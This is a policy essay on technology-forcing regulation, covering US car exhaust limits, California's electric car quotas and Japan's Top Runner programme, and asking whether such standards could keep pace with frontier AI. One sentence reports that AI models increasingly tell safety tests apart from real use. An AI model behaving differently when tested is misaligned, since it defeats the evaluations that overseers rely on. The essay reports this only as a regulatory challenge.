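# Technology-forcing standards and the speed of frontier AI: can rules keep pace?

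## What technology-forcing standards are and why speed is a problem

A technology-forcing standard is a binding requirement, with a deadline, that no available technology can meet when the regulator sets it. Firms must invent the technology, or make a laboratory version practical, before the deadline. Governments have used such standards mostly against pollution, and the usual example is the limits on car exhaust that the US Congress enacted in 1970. It is much less clear whether the approach could work for frontier models (general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability so far reached). The classic standards gave an industry years to meet a single numerical limit, whereas frontier models and the dangers they pose change within months.

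### How forcing works

A technology-forcing standard sets a target beyond current practice, a deadline and a penalty for missing it, and usually lets firms choose how to comply. The National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) adds the condition that experiments or pilot projects must already have shown that some technology could meet the target, even though it is not yet widely sold. Regulators have sometimes set such standards with less evidence than that.

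*Radical Technology-Forcing in Environmental Regulation* (McGarity, 1994) describes one such case, the pesticide mirex. Mirex killed fire ants in the American South, but it also caused cancer in laboratory mice, and a survey found it in the body fat of many people in the states where the government sprayed it. The only other registered product that killed fire ants was chlordane, which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was already moving to cancel. Officials worried that without a pesticide the ants would spread across the South and Midwest. Lawyers at the EPA and at an environmental group answered that nobody would develop a substitute while the government was giving mirex away for free, and that a ban would create a market for one. In the mid-1970s the parties agreed to phase mirex out completely over two years. The penalty was the loss of the product, and the chemical industry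 was free to choose what to make instead. Four companies applied to register substitutes well before the deadline.

The lawyers' argument applies to technology-forcing standards in general. A firm that spends money on a cleaner product often cannot recover it, because the buyer gets little of the benefit. A standard changes this by keeping dirtier products off the market. Most pollution law does not go this far. *Technology-Based?* (Colburn, 2017) describes the typical US rule as one that ties a polluter's duties to solutions that are "available" or "achievable". Such a rule brings the worst performers up to the level of the best. By McGarity's account, industries met nearly all of the first round of limits under the 1972 US water pollution law by adding existing equipment at the end of the pipe. Los Angeles County had even less power over cars in the 1950s. Its lawyers advised that it could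 not require an exhaust device until a satisfactory one was on the market.

US law has since accepted the stronger approach. Johnson (2016), in *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry*, cites the Supreme Court's 1976 decision in *Union Electric Company v. EPA*, which let states set emission limits that no feasible commercial technology could yet meet, where clean-air goals required it. But a legal deadline is not necessarily credible. McGarity writes that those same clean-air goals quickly lost their technology-forcing power when it became apparent that the EPA would extend or ignore the deadlines.

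The regulator also has to decide how strict the limit should be. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, stress that this requires enough knowledge of the technology to see where it could go and an accurate view of how inventive the industry is. A limit that is too easy to meet forces no new technology, and one that is too hard may lead to an expensive failure.

### One heater, four rules

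Regulators can write the same ambition into law in quite different ways. Suppose that several firms sell an indoor heater that burns paraffin and gives off carbon monoxide, a poisonous gas. The cleanest model in the shops emits 40 milligrams an hour, and a university laboratory has built one that emits 5. (Heater and numbers are imaginary.)

| Kind of standard | The rule for the heater | What an inspector checks |
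|---|---|---|
| Design standard | From 2032, every new heater must contain a catalyst of the laboratory's pattern. | The part |
| Performance-based standard | From 2032, no new heater may emit more than 5 milligrams of carbon monoxide an hour in the official test. | The test result |
| Management-based rule | From 2028, each maker must study how its heaters could poison people, write a plan to prevent it, follow the plan and revise it every year. | The plan and the records |
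| Adaptive standard | From 2032, the limit is 5 milligrams an hour. Every two years it falls to the level of the cleanest heater then on sale. | The test result, against the current limit |

Coglianese (2019), in *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, classifies rules by whether they require means or ends, and by whether they target one link in the chain of causes or the whole problem. A design standard requires a means at one link, such as fitting a particular catalyst. A performance-based standard requires an end at one link, such as keeping emissions within a limit. A management-based rule requires a means, planning, to address a whole problem such as poisoning. General duties, such as keeping a workplace free from recognised hazards, require an end that covers the whole problem.

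An adaptive standard has no cell of its own because its defining feature is a built-in procedure for changing its content. That procedure may follow a schedule, a trigger or, as with the heater, a formula. A legislator could attach one to any of the other three. Carlson and Burtraw explain in *Lessons from the Clean Air Act* that adaptability is desirable because a climate policy has to last for decades, during which scientific, technological and economic information will change.

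Performance standards and design standards can both force technology. Lee and colleagues note that a regulator can set a performance level that nothing yet reaches or name a device that nobody has finished developing. In practice, a performance standard can work much like a design standard. A US car safety rule of 1970 was written as a performance standard that limited the injuries to a dummy in a frontal crash at up to 30 miles an hour, but the Secretary of Transportation had already made plain that he meant airbags. Coglianese makes the general point that if only one method can reach the required end today, a performance-based rule gives a firm no more freedom than a design standard would. The management-based rule for the heater differs from both because it sets no target beyond current practice, so a maker could comply with a careful plan to print larger warning labels.

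US governments have long preferred performance-based rules. According to The Regulatory Review's *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards*, a 2011 executive order told agencies to use them whenever feasible. Such rules require someone to be able to measure performance, and to keep measuring the right thing when firms start to design for the test. Management-based regulation suits cases where outcomes are hard to measure and the firm knows its own risks best. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) uses that name for what earlier writers had called "enforced self-regulation", a term that suggests both its appeal and its risk. People in industry and government often call both kinds of rule "performance-based", and the National Academies committee whose work Coglianese presents found little systematic evidence on which designs do better, so a rule's label is a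 poor guide to whether it will keep pace with technology.

### The objection from speed

The worry that law can't keep pace with technology predates frontier AI. In 1986 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, warned that technological change was outpacing the legal structure around it. Legal scholars took up the problem in the 2000s, mostly in relation to nanotechnology, biotechnology and the internet, and in 2011 the law professor Gary Marchant and two co-editors used the phrase "the pacing problem" in the subtitle of a book. In ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018), Marchant defined it briefly as "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation".

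Part of the problem is legal. US agencies must do so much analysis, review and legal defence for each rule that they become slow to write new rules and reluctant to reopen old ones, which administrative lawyers call "ossification". For example, McGarity recounts that the US workplace safety agency proposed a tighter exposure limit for asbestos in October 1975 and issued the final one in June 1986. Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that such delay is catastrophic in a field like AI, where a narrowly drawn rule may be useless or even harmful by the time it takes effect.

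Applied to technology-forcing standards, the objection runs as follows.

1. Forcing worked where the target stayed fixed for years.
2. The target stayed fixed because the product and its harm changed slowly.
3. Frontier AI and its dangers change within months.
4. So a target set today will be obsolete or irrelevant by its deadline.

Premise 1 is roughly right as a report of past successes, although in the mirex case "years" meant two. But the conclusion does not follow unless forcing works *only* where the target stays fixed, and a handful of successes cannot establish that.

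Premise 2 is open to a historical challenge. Johnson doubts that the car was ever a "mature" product, in the sense of a static one, and suggests that its first two decades on the mass market brought changes as radical as those of digital technology today. She also notes that nobody in the 1970s foresaw that emissions and safety rules would help turn the car into a computer on wheels. This is a good corrective, but it weakens the premise less than it might seem to, because a forcing standard has to cope only with the change between the day a regulator sets the target and the day it falls due. Over five or ten years, cars still burned fuel and sent the exhaust out of a pipe, whatever else engineers changed.

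Few people who follow AI would dispute premise 3 in its broad form. In the year to February 2026, for instance, the coding tasks that AI agents could reliably complete grew from ones that take a programmer under ten minutes to ones that take about half an hour. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call the resulting problem an "evidence dilemma", because acting early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

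There are three main replies, and they attack different steps.

The case for a performance-based standard denies half of premise 2. On this view, the target stayed valid because the harm stayed the same, even as the product changed. A limit of 5 milligrams an hour means the same thing for a paraffin heater, a gas heater or one not yet invented. If the same is true of AI, models can change at any speed, provided that the regulator can define the harm without referring to how a model works. The argument depends on that condition, but premise 3 is about the dangers as well as the systems.

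Supporters of adaptive standards can accept premises 2 and 3 but reject the implicit claim in premise 1 that only a fixed target can force technology. They think a moving target can too, if firms know in advance how it will move. For this reason, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) calls for standard-setting for frontier models to allow rapid iteration. But a firm deciding whether to spend heavily on a new technique wants to know what the rule will be when the work is finished. That is harder to predict if the limit can be tightened quickly, because the same procedure can usually loosen it quickly too.

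A limit on the speed of development would make premise 3 false by holding the product still, or nearly still, while the rule and the safety techniques catch up. A mild version appears in the same proposal by Anderljung and colleagues, which lists avoiding large jumps in capability between model generations among the standards that frontier developers might have to meet. Unlike the other replies, a speed limit doesn't require a cleverly drafted target, but it does require a government willing and able to hold back a technology of great economic and military value, and some way to measure a jump in capability.

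Dickinson would reject technology-forcing altogether. He accepts something close to this conclusion, but infers from it that legislatures should mostly leave new technology alone and let courts apply general principles of negligence, fraud and product liability to the facts. Broad principles do age better than precise rules, but courts have a weak record as a substitute for forcing. In *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement* (1970), a neighbour asked New York's highest court to shut down a dirty cement plant even though no clean-up technology was available. The court refused, which McGarity attributes to a lack of confidence that the company would find a solution if it faced closure in eighteen months. Congress began to write forcing statutes partly in response to such caution.

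### What exactly changes

The product, the harm and the test that connects them can change separately, but the claim that "AI changes too fast" treats them as one. The heater example again makes them easy to tell apart.

If the makers switch from paraffin to an alcohol gel, a design standard that names a catalyst for paraffin burners becomes useless. A performance-based limit on carbon monoxide still applies without amendment, but it may stop forcing any change if every gel heater happens to emit only 2 milligrams an hour. In the objection's conclusion, "obsolete" means that the industry has passed the target for reasons of its own.

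Now suppose the gel gives off formaldehyde, which nobody thought to limit. Every heater passes, but people fall ill. The target has become irrelevant, which is worse than obsolete because nobody can see the problem in the compliance data. A management-based rule does better here, at least in principle, because it requires the maker to look for new ways a heater could hurt someone. Unforeseen harms are also a concern with frontier models. Anderljung and colleagues put unexpected dangerous capabilities first among the features that make such models hard to regulate.

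A test can fail to measure a product's harm even when neither the product nor the harm has changed. Following the historian Lee Vinsel, Johnson observes that a performance standard consists of a criterion and a testing protocol. The criterion means little once the protocol no longer reflects real use. A heater's official test might run for one hour, for example, while people leave the heater on all night. Or a maker might fit a control that recognises the test chamber and turns the flame down. Similarly, Bengio and colleagues report that AI models now distinguish safety tests from real use more often.

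Regulators can also change the measure themselves. If other parts of the law are fixed to the old measure, this can cause more trouble than a wholly fixed or wholly adjustable law would. In 1990 Congress gave US states duties that grew more onerous the further they exceeded the ozone limit then in force, 0.12 parts per million averaged over an hour. The same statute required the EPA to review that limit every five years. In 1997 the agency changed both the number and the way of calculating it, so the scale of duties no longer matched the limit, and years of litigation followed.

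### Two measures for comparing cases

Whether a rule keeps pace depends on two lengths of time, and it helps to estimate both for every regulated technology, be it a car, a vaccine or an AI model.

One is the time the regulated thing takes to change materially, meaning enough that the rule as written would no longer bind or track the harm. A new colour of heater does not count, and neither does a new AI model that poses no new danger. The product, the harm and the test can change at different speeds, so the relevant speed is that of whichever first makes the rule ineffective.

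The other is the time the rule takes to change. If the law sets a review cycle, a regular interval between revisions, that interval is the natural figure to use. Otherwise, it is the time from a proposal to a binding revision, including any notice firms get before the new version applies.

The time it takes to revise a rule matters only in relation to how fast the product changes. If a product changes materially every six months and its rule every five years, ten generations of the product go by under each version of the rule. The asbestos limit took almost eleven years to revise, which was a scandal for the workers who breathed the fibres in the meantime, but asbestos fibres did not change between 1975 and 1986, so the proposal was not out of date. The judges in the US government's antitrust case against Microsoft had a shorter delay but a harder problem, because in 2001 they were ruling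 on conduct from six years before and the software at issue was already obsolete.

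## The 1970 US limits on car exhaust

On 31 December 1970 an amended Clean Air Act gave carmakers five or six model years to remove about 90% of the main pollutants from car exhaust. The EPA and Congress postponed the limits at least four times, and Congress gave up the strictest one for more than a decade, so the law is not the example of success through a fixed target that it seems to be. Carmakers nevertheless began to fit catalytic converters, which clean the exhaust before it leaves the car, in the model year that the original law had named.

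### The limits and the industry's reply

As Judge Leventhal (1973) recounts in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus*, laws of 1965 and 1967 let the US health department set only limits that existing technology could meet. Progress was slow, and in 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers for conspiring to delay emission controls. Congress then wrote the required reductions into the statute. Senator Cooper's reason, according to the Congressional Record for 1970, was that companies would not make their greatest effort unless the law fixed the standards. He added that cars lasted ten years on average, so even a perfectly clean model would need a decade to replace the dirty ones.

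The U.S. Congress required cars from model year 1975 on to emit at least 90% less hydrocarbons (mostly unburnt fuel) and carbon monoxide than the 1970 rules allowed. Cars from model year 1976 on had to emit at least 90% less nitrogen oxides, which form at high temperatures in the engine, than 1971 cars actually emitted. *Milestones*, an EPA timeline, gives the resulting limits as 0.41 grams per mile for hydrocarbons, 3.4 for carbon monoxide and 0.4 for nitrogen oxides. A car had to stay within the limits for five years or 50,000 miles. Makers could not sell a model without a certificate, and they faced a penalty of up to $10,000 for each car sold in breach. The standard was performance-based, because makers could choose how to comply.

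Carmakers replied that the limits were impossible. Lee and colleagues quote a 1970 press statement by Lee Iacocca, then an executive vice president of Ford, who warned of "irreparable damage to the American economy". Senator Edmund Muskie, the chief sponsor, partly agreed that the limits were out of reach. According to the National Research Council, he said that industries would have to do "what seems to be impossible at the present time". Johnson writes in *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile* that Phil Myers, the president of the automotive engineers' society, unlike the carmakers, supported regulation in 1970 because drivers would not choose to pay more for cleaner cars.

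### Repeated postponements

The act's only exception was a one-year suspension of the 1975 limits, which a carmaker could request from the EPA starting in January 1972. The agency had to answer within 60 days. It could agree only if a suspension was essential to the public interest or public health, the makers had tried in good faith to meet the limits, and the maker had shown that effective technology was not available in time. The National Academy of Sciences also had to have studied the question without indicating that the technology existed.

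Volvo applied in March 1972, and International Harvester, Ford, Chrysler and General Motors soon followed. William Ruckelshaus, the head of the EPA, refused all five in May. His evidence was thin. Carmakers and their suppliers had tested about 500 cars, of which only one met the limits for both hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide, and it had not run the full 50,000 miles. So his staff predicted the outcome from a much shorter run:

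emissions at 50,000 miles = emissions at 4,000 miles × deterioration factor

The factor represents how much the emission controls wear out. For Ford's hydrocarbons the EPA used 0.80, which implies that a car gets cleaner as it ages, whereas the National Academy had used 2.5. A car that emits 0.3 grams a mile at 4,000 miles would end at 0.24 and pass under the EPA's factor, but would end at 0.75 and fail badly under the Academy's.

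The four American firms appealed, and in February 1973 the federal appeals court in Washington sent the decision back to the EPA. Judge Leventhal accepted that the agency could count on technology still under development, but found its forecast too shaky. He also reasoned that a needless suspension would make the air slightly dirtier for one year, while a mistaken refusal could, in theory, close an industry on which about one American job in seven depended. Leventhal expected the EPA to relax the limits at the last moment rather than let this happen. But relaxing them late would punish the firm that had prepared best, which at the time seemed to be Ford. The available controls made cars more expensive and less pleasant to drive, and Ford would already have tooled up for them when its rivals were allowed to meet looser limits.

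Ruckelshaus held new hearings and changed his mind. His ruling of 11 April 1973 suspended the 1975 limits for a year (U.S. Senate, *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency*, 1973). With better data, his staff were now confident that General Motors could certify cars making up at least 93% of its sales, Ford 55%, American Motors and International Harvester 26% each, and Chrysler none. The figure for the whole industry was 66%. Ruckelshaus worried even more about manufacturing. The industry would need over ten million catalysts in the first year and had no real experience of mass-producing them. Two suppliers of catalyst parts shared the carmakers' fears, and he gave their testimony weight because a delay would cost them money.

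In place of the suspended limits, Ruckelshaus set interim limits for 1975 cars of 1.5 grams for hydrocarbons and 15 for carbon monoxide. These were more than 80% below the emissions of a car without controls, compared with about 95% for the statutory limits. He set stricter limits of 0.9 and 9.0 grams for California, which had about a tenth of US car sales, to force catalysts onto all cars there first.

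Congress granted the second postponement, so cars of model year 1976 had to meet only the interim limits of 1975. The Congressional Record for 1974 contains a bill to help meet the country's fuel needs, with a section on vehicle emissions. The Congressional Research Service (2020) lists that year's Energy Supply and Environmental Coordination Act among the laws that amended the Clean Air Act. In March 1975 Russell Train, by then head of the EPA, used the 1974 act to suspend the hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide limits for one more year, so cars of model year 1977 still faced limits of 1.5 and 15 grams. Pressure to relax the limits further continued. In May 1975 two White House aides, Loen and Leppert (1975), in *Auto Emission Standards*, passed on comments on a draft statement in which President Ford recalled that he had asked Congress to modify the car provisions.

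The largest postponement came in 1977. The Environmental Law Reporter (1977) describes a three-week deadlock in committee, followed by a compromise that set limits of 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons from 1980, and 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide and 1.0 gram of nitrogen oxides from 1981. The old nitrogen oxide limit of 0.4 grams became a nonbinding research objective. The U.S. Congress' *Clean Air Act Amendments of 1977* (1977) became law on 7 August.

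The table below compares the 1970 plan with the limits that actually applied to new petrol cars, as listed in the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Federal Exhaust Emission Certification Standards*.

| Pollutant | 1970 target (grams per mile) | Model year due | Limit in force that year | Model year the target took effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 | 1975 | 1.5 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 | 15 | 1981 |
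| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 | 1976 | 3.1 | 1994 |

The nitrogen oxide target returned in a new round of standards under a 1990 law, and carmakers phased it in over three years. EPA's *The History of Reducing Tailpipe Emissions* (1999) presents the changes of 1977 as the first tightening of the standards. The 1977 limits were tighter than those then in force, but looser than those Congress had promised in 1970.

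### The catalyst arrived in 1975 anyway

No new car of model year 1974 had a catalyst, but by the National Research Council's figures, 81% had one in model year 1975. The exhaust passed over a bed containing small amounts of platinum, palladium and rhodium, where hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide reacted with oxygen to form mostly water and carbon dioxide. Lead from petrol spoils the catalyst, so the EPA had also issued a rule to make suitable unleaded petrol generally available by July 1974.

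Ruckelshaus had not expected this, because he thought most models outside California could meet the interim limits without a catalyst. The deadline he had just lifted probably explains much of the difference. To have a chance of meeting it in 1975, firms had by the spring of 1973 already committed to factories and tools while the design was still under development, and had dropped their usual practice of trying a new part on a few models first. Firms may also have preferred catalysts because the alternative, adjusting the engine, had made cars of the early 1970s run worse and burn more fuel. If the deadline does explain much of the difference, it had much of its effect before the EPA withdrew it.

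Nitrogen oxides were harder to control because the first catalysts worked by adding oxygen to pollutants, while nitrogen oxides have to lose oxygen to become harmless. A "three-way" catalyst can do both at once, provided that the engine keeps the mixture very close to 14.7 parts of air to one of fuel by weight. This requires an oxygen sensor in the exhaust and a computer that corrects the flow of fuel. The share of new cars with a three-way catalyst, fuel injection or both rose from under 5% in 1980 to 69% in 1981, when the limit of 1.0 grams took effect. The relaxed limit was therefore still strict enough to force a new technology.

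The standard was performance-based, so carmakers could choose how to meet it, and they chose different technologies. Lee, Veloso and Hounshell (2007), in *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation*, note that in 1975 Honda introduced a new kind of engine and Chrysler a "lean-burn" one as alternatives to the catalyst. Firms that chose catalysts also built them differently, with Ford using a single block and General Motors a container of pellets.

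The industry was wrong that the technology was impossible, since new cars had to meet the full hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide limits within six years of the original deadline. But it had a case that the deadline itself was too early, because even the EPA's more careful estimate left a third of sales in doubt.

### What moved and what did not

The deadlines changed for all three pollutants, and so did one of the limits. The rules also covered fewer vehicles after Leventhal ruled that Congress had meant "light duty vehicles" to be passenger cars and that the 1975 limits did not apply to light trucks. The EPA also proposed easing certification by letting a maker replace the catalyst once during the 50,000-mile test.

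Much else stayed the same. The law regulated the same three pollutants throughout, in grams per mile, and cars still burned petrol in piston engines. The official driving test stayed the same from model year 1975, although the EPA had changed it twice shortly before. In 1972 the hydrocarbon limit rose from 2.2 to 3.4 grams, but the rule became stricter because the new test was harder. The carbon monoxide limit for 1974 cars was 39 grams by the test then in use but only 28 by the test that replaced it. If the EPA had kept changing the test, engineers would have struggled to tell how far a 1973 prototype was from a 1980 target.

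Congress did allow for the possibility that the product would change. If a maker submitted a new kind of engine that gave off some other dangerous pollutant, the EPA could withhold the certificate until it had set a limit for that pollutant. This deals in advance with the formaldehyde problem of the imaginary heater, at least where somebody notices the new pollutant. (Real cars emit formaldehyde too, and the federal table has no limit for it until model year 2004.)

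By the two measures set out earlier, the rule changed faster than the technology, which is the reverse of the usual worry about pace. The government revised the rule at least four times in seven years because cars were changing too slowly to meet it, and the piston engine outlasted every version. The three limits then stayed the same from model year 1981 until 1994. The premise that the target was fixed therefore holds for the hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide limits and the shared method of measuring them, but not for the deadlines or the nitrogen oxide limit.

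### Why a slow product helped

Carmakers needed about two years to prepare tools and factories for a new model, although engineers could keep improving the design during that time. The model years also overlapped. The 1975 models would go on sale in the late summer of 1974, and certification tests for the 1976 models would start that autumn. On this schedule, a limit announced a few months ahead could have changed very little, but carmakers could plan a car from the start around a limit announced five years ahead.

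The tests were slow too. To show that a system lasted, a company had to drive a car for 50,000 miles. By March 1973, almost a year after General Motors began running its latest test fleet, six of the cars had completed the distance. Three met the 1975 limits at the end and two more came close. In May 1972, no maker had got a single car that far. A General Motors witness told the EPA that the company was on "a very steep learning curve". The results were useful because the engines the company planned to sell in 1975 were much like those it had started testing in 1972. If it had been replacing its engines every six months, each test result would have been for a car it no longer made.

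Suppliers also benefited from a stable product and a known limit. A firm such as Corning or Engelhard could develop a catalyst for other companies' cars because it could assume that those cars would still have a hot exhaust pipe when the catalyst was ready. California's earlier policy, which followed technology instead of forcing it, had given suppliers much less to rely on. As the Air & Waste Management Association (2009) recounts, independent firms developed four devices, the carmakers used none of them, and many of the developers left the field, complaining that the state's process was too unreliable to justify the investment.

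The changing dates did impose some costs on suppliers. At the 1973 hearings, five of them warned that starting in California alone would raise the price of catalyst parts because they would lose economies of scale. Ford and General Motors put the likely increase at no more than $45 a car. Johnson reports that even companies facing regulation in the 1970s demanded that the government settle the rules, since uncertainty could be a greater threat than the rules themselves. Congress later acknowledged this point for heavy vehicles in a clause of the U.S. Code (2010) headed "lead time and stability".

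### The regulator's credibility and the patent record

The slow pace of change in cars can't fully explain why the exhaust limits worked, because a federal airbag rule for the same companies and the same product largely failed. General Motors sold only about 10,000 cars with airbags between 1974 and 1976, then stopped offering them. Airbags did not return as standard equipment until the late 1980s.

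In *Implementing technology-forcing policies* (2005), Gerard and Lave study how the 1970 act led to advanced emission controls. Their 2002 paper, as summarised by Lee and colleagues, attributes the contrast with airbags to the regulator's credibility. The road safety agency could postpone its own standard, so carmakers had good reason to lobby it. The EPA was harder to fight because it needed an act of Congress to grant delays. Lee and colleagues object that this explanation treats the technology as a "black box". Airbags and advanced emission controls had both reached the market by the mid-1970s, but that does not show that they were equally ready, especially when each required carmakers and suppliers to develop a complex system together.

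The credibility argument seems broadly right about who could grant a delay, but it needs some qualification. The EPA granted one delay by itself in 1973 and another under the 1974 act in 1975, and Congress granted two more directly. The ultimate penalty was not believable either, since a federal judge had written that nobody would ever shut the industry down. In 1972 a carmaker could reasonably believe that a severe limit was coming at some point and that no official could bargain it away indefinitely. That was evidently enough for Ford and General Motors to start building factories. Chrysler still opposed even a limited introduction of catalysts in 1975.

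Patents offer a more systematic test. In *Linking Induced Technological Change*, Lee and colleagues counted 2,098 successful US patent applications for car emission controls between 1970 and 1998. They compared the yearly counts with the estimated cost of the control devices, their measure of how strict the rules were. Applications rose sharply in the early 1970s, fell from the middle of the decade and stayed below fifty a year until the late 1980s. The link with cost was statistically significant for 1970–73 and 1990–93, the periods of the two most ambitious laws, and stronger in the first. It held for both carmakers and suppliers.

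For 1978–81 the link was weakly negative, although the limits were still tightening. Lee and colleagues suggest that the 1977 delay may have reduced the urgency. They also suggest that the industry may have already developed the three-way catalyst by the mid-1970s and only doubted that it could perfect it in time. Patent counts alone can't establish whether the delay reduced invention or most of the inventing was already over.

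There are other reasons the evidence is weaker than the match in timing suggests. The study assumes that device costs did not change between 1970 and 1972, when the most important effect is supposed to begin. Lee and colleagues compared emissions and safety and found that safety patents rose and fell in much the same pattern as emission patents, even though the airbag rule did not achieve its aim, so patents are a better measure of effort than of success. The two papers also differ on whether emission patents simply followed the general trend in car patents, with one finding no significant relationship and the other a strong one. Aldy, Auffhammer and colleagues reviewed the record of the Clean Air Act and concluded that nobody had yet rigorously evaluated its specific technology requirements.

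Still, the industry had made little progress on exhaust in the 1960s, so the 1970 limits were very likely a reason it put catalysts on four fifths of its new cars in 1975. Emission patents began to rise again in the late 1980s, as California and then Congress prepared the laws that finally made 0.4 grams of nitrogen oxides a binding limit.

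## California's electric car quotas and Japan's Top Runner programme

Congress revised its 1970 exhaust limits more often than it had planned. California's 1990 quota for electric cars, by contrast, came with a review every two years, and Japan's Top Runner programme of 1998 resets its targets by a formula. California set its quota far beyond anything on the market and spent most of the next two decades lowering it. Japan based its targets on products already on sale and usually raised them.

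### California's quotas and their reviews

In September 1990 the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air pollution regulator, ordered large carmakers to sell some cars with no polluting emissions. According to *The California Zero-Emission Vehicle Mandate*, a study of the policy up to 2004, such cars had to make up 2% of each company's sales in the state from 1998, 5% from 2001 and 10% from 2003. CARB held reviews every two years to monitor progress and consult the industry and others.

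The quota worked much like a design standard because only battery-powered cars qualified at the time. It was formally performance-based because CARB did not prescribe a technology. The quota had to force the development of better batteries, and Legal Planet's *California's Electric Car Culture* (2024) notes that the technology advanced more slowly than regulators had expected.

Meanwhile, petrol cars improved faster than carmakers had said they could. The 1990 package also contained an "ultra-low" emission limit, which US firms attacked as unrealistically expensive. In January 1995, Honda announced that it could meet this limit with a petrol engine at reasonable cost, according to *A Brief History of Technology-Forcing Motor Vehicle Regulations* (Miller and Solomon, 2009). A Ford spokesperson then remarked that probably every manufacturer had some vehicles that clean. Cleaner petrol engines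 reduced the benefit of replacing a new petrol car with an electric one. CARB's chairman, Alan Lloyd, countered in 2000 that even the cleanest engine pollutes more as it ages.

The main revisions before electric cars became common were these.

| Year | What CARB changed | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Dropped the quotas for 1998 to 2002 but kept 10% for 2003 | Batteries were not ready |
| 1998 | Let very clean petrol cars fill up to six of the ten percentage points | Near-zero-emission engines had appeared |
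| 2001 | Cut the number of true zero-emission cars, gave credit for hybrids, and planned a rise in the overall quota to 16% by 2018 | Few cars to buy, uncertain demand, high cost |
| 2003 | Restarted the programme from 2005 and let carmakers comply by building about 250 fuel-cell cars between them by 2008 | A court had blocked the 2001 version |
| 2008 | Cut the next fuel-cell target from 25,000 cars to 7,500 and asked for plug-in hybrids to fill the gap | Fuel cells and batteries still cost too much |

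CARB presented the early changes as flexibility. *ARB Maintains Drive to Zero-Emissions* reports that the board upheld the mandate but told its staff to propose changes to address supply, demand and cost. According to CARB's *California Light-Duty Motor Vehicle Emission Control Timeline* (2026), the resulting rule required between 4,450 and 15,450 zero-emission cars starting in 2003. Californians bought well over a million new cars a year, so the original 10% requirement had fallen to about 1% at most.

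The 2001 revision also led to a lawsuit. To encourage hybrids, then a new technology, CARB had given extra credit for high fuel economy. Carmakers argued that only the federal government could regulate fuel economy, and they sued in January 2002. A federal judge stopped CARB from enforcing the revised version for model years 2003 and 2004.

An independent panel reported to CARB on the state of the technology in 2006. During a later revision of the quota, Automotive Fleet reported that the largest carmakers wanted more time to bring down the cost of batteries and fuel cells. They also complained that energy companies and governments had not built the hydrogen stations that fuel-cell cars would need. The quota bound only the carmakers, who could not sensibly meet it unless others built the necessary infrastructure.

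CARB could revise the rule quickly. It opened the 2008 rulemaking on 8 February, according to its statement of reasons, and the new version took effect on 17 April 2009, about fourteen months later. Batteries took much longer to improve, and as with the exhaust limits, CARB had to keep revising the rule because the technology was late.

### What the mandate produced

By about 2000 the major carmakers had put a little over 2,000 battery-powered cars on the road. Legal Planet suggests that the mandate may have prompted the best known of them, General Motors' EV1. But General Motors had already shown a prototype in January 1990, months before CARB acted, and advances like that had encouraged the board to set the mandate.

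Miller and Solomon call the mandate perhaps the most extreme case of technology forcing, but they disagree that it failed. They say it rapidly advanced electric vehicle technology, and that hybrids reached the market sooner because they used the improved batteries and other parts. This is plausible for the components but less convincing for the hybrid car as a whole, because Toyota began selling one in Japan in 1997, before California gave credit for hybrids.

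The mandate's trading system may have mattered more. Firms that sold more zero-emission cars than required could sell their surplus credits to firms that sold too few. Tesla, which made only zero-emission cars, earned about $68 million from these credits in the first quarter of 2013, several times its profit in what was its first profitable quarter. Even after the quota was weakened, credit sales gave a new company income for doing what established carmakers had said they could not do.

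*California*, a summary of the state's programme, gives the later goal as 1.5 million zero-emission vehicles by 2025. Californians had bought that many by 2023. Electric cars and plug-in hybrids first passed 10% of new sales in 2021, eighteen years after the original target date, and reached about a quarter in 2024. By then subsidies, cheap lithium-ion cells and Chinese mass production were also raising sales, so nobody can say how much of the growth the mandate caused. It probably sustained some research and firms that would otherwise have stopped.

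Once the technology arrived, CARB raised the quotas again, requiring in 2022 that they reach 35% for model year 2026 and 100% by 2035. California needs a federal waiver to set its own car standards, and the EPA granted one for these quotas in December 2024. In June 2025 Congress and President Trump cancelled the waiver by a joint resolution, and California and ten other states sued the same day. California cannot enforce the 2026 quota or any later one unless the courts restore the waiver. The decision also affects other states, which have long copied California's mandate. Ten had done so by the time of the Automotive Fleet report.

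### How Top Runner sets a target

Japan had efficiency standards for refrigerators, air conditioners and cars from 1979. Officials based them largely on what manufacturers said was possible. After the Kyoto climate agreement, a revision of the law in June 1998 replaced this approach with Top Runner. The programme began with 11 kinds of product and covered 31 by March 2015, according to the government's brochure *Top Runner Program* (2015).

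The procedure runs as follows.

1. A working group decides how to test the product and divides it into classes, so that a large television does not have to match a small one.
2. It measures everything on sale and finds the most efficient model in each class. It leaves out custom-made goods, models sold at a loss to improve a company's image, and immature or rare technologies.
3. It estimates how much the best model could improve and adds that to the target.
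4. It chooses a target year, three to ten years ahead.
5. From that year, each manufacturer's average in each class, weighted by the number of units shipped, has to reach the target.
6. After the target year, the government reviews the results and can start again from the new best model.

Steps 1 to 4 and the legal formalities usually take about a year and a half. The brochure contrasts this with the United States, where officials set a minimum that every product must meet, so they have to study the economics at length. A Top Runner target is easier to defend because it is based on an existing product. It also applies to a firm's average, so the firm can keep selling a less efficient model if enough customers want it.

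A recent target for disk drives shows the arithmetic. In METI's *取りまとめ（磁気ディスク装置判断基準等）* (2020), a working group of Japan's industry ministry (METI) set a target for the large storage units used in data centres. The measure is watts of power per gigabyte of storage, so lower is better. In fiscal 2015 the best unit of the main type used 0.00191 watts per gigabyte. The group asked the industry which of a dozen techniques would improve on this by 2023, and only one looked likely to, which was to fit nine disks into a drive. That would raise capacity by 29%, so the power needed per gigabyte would fall by:

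1 − 1/1.29 = 22%
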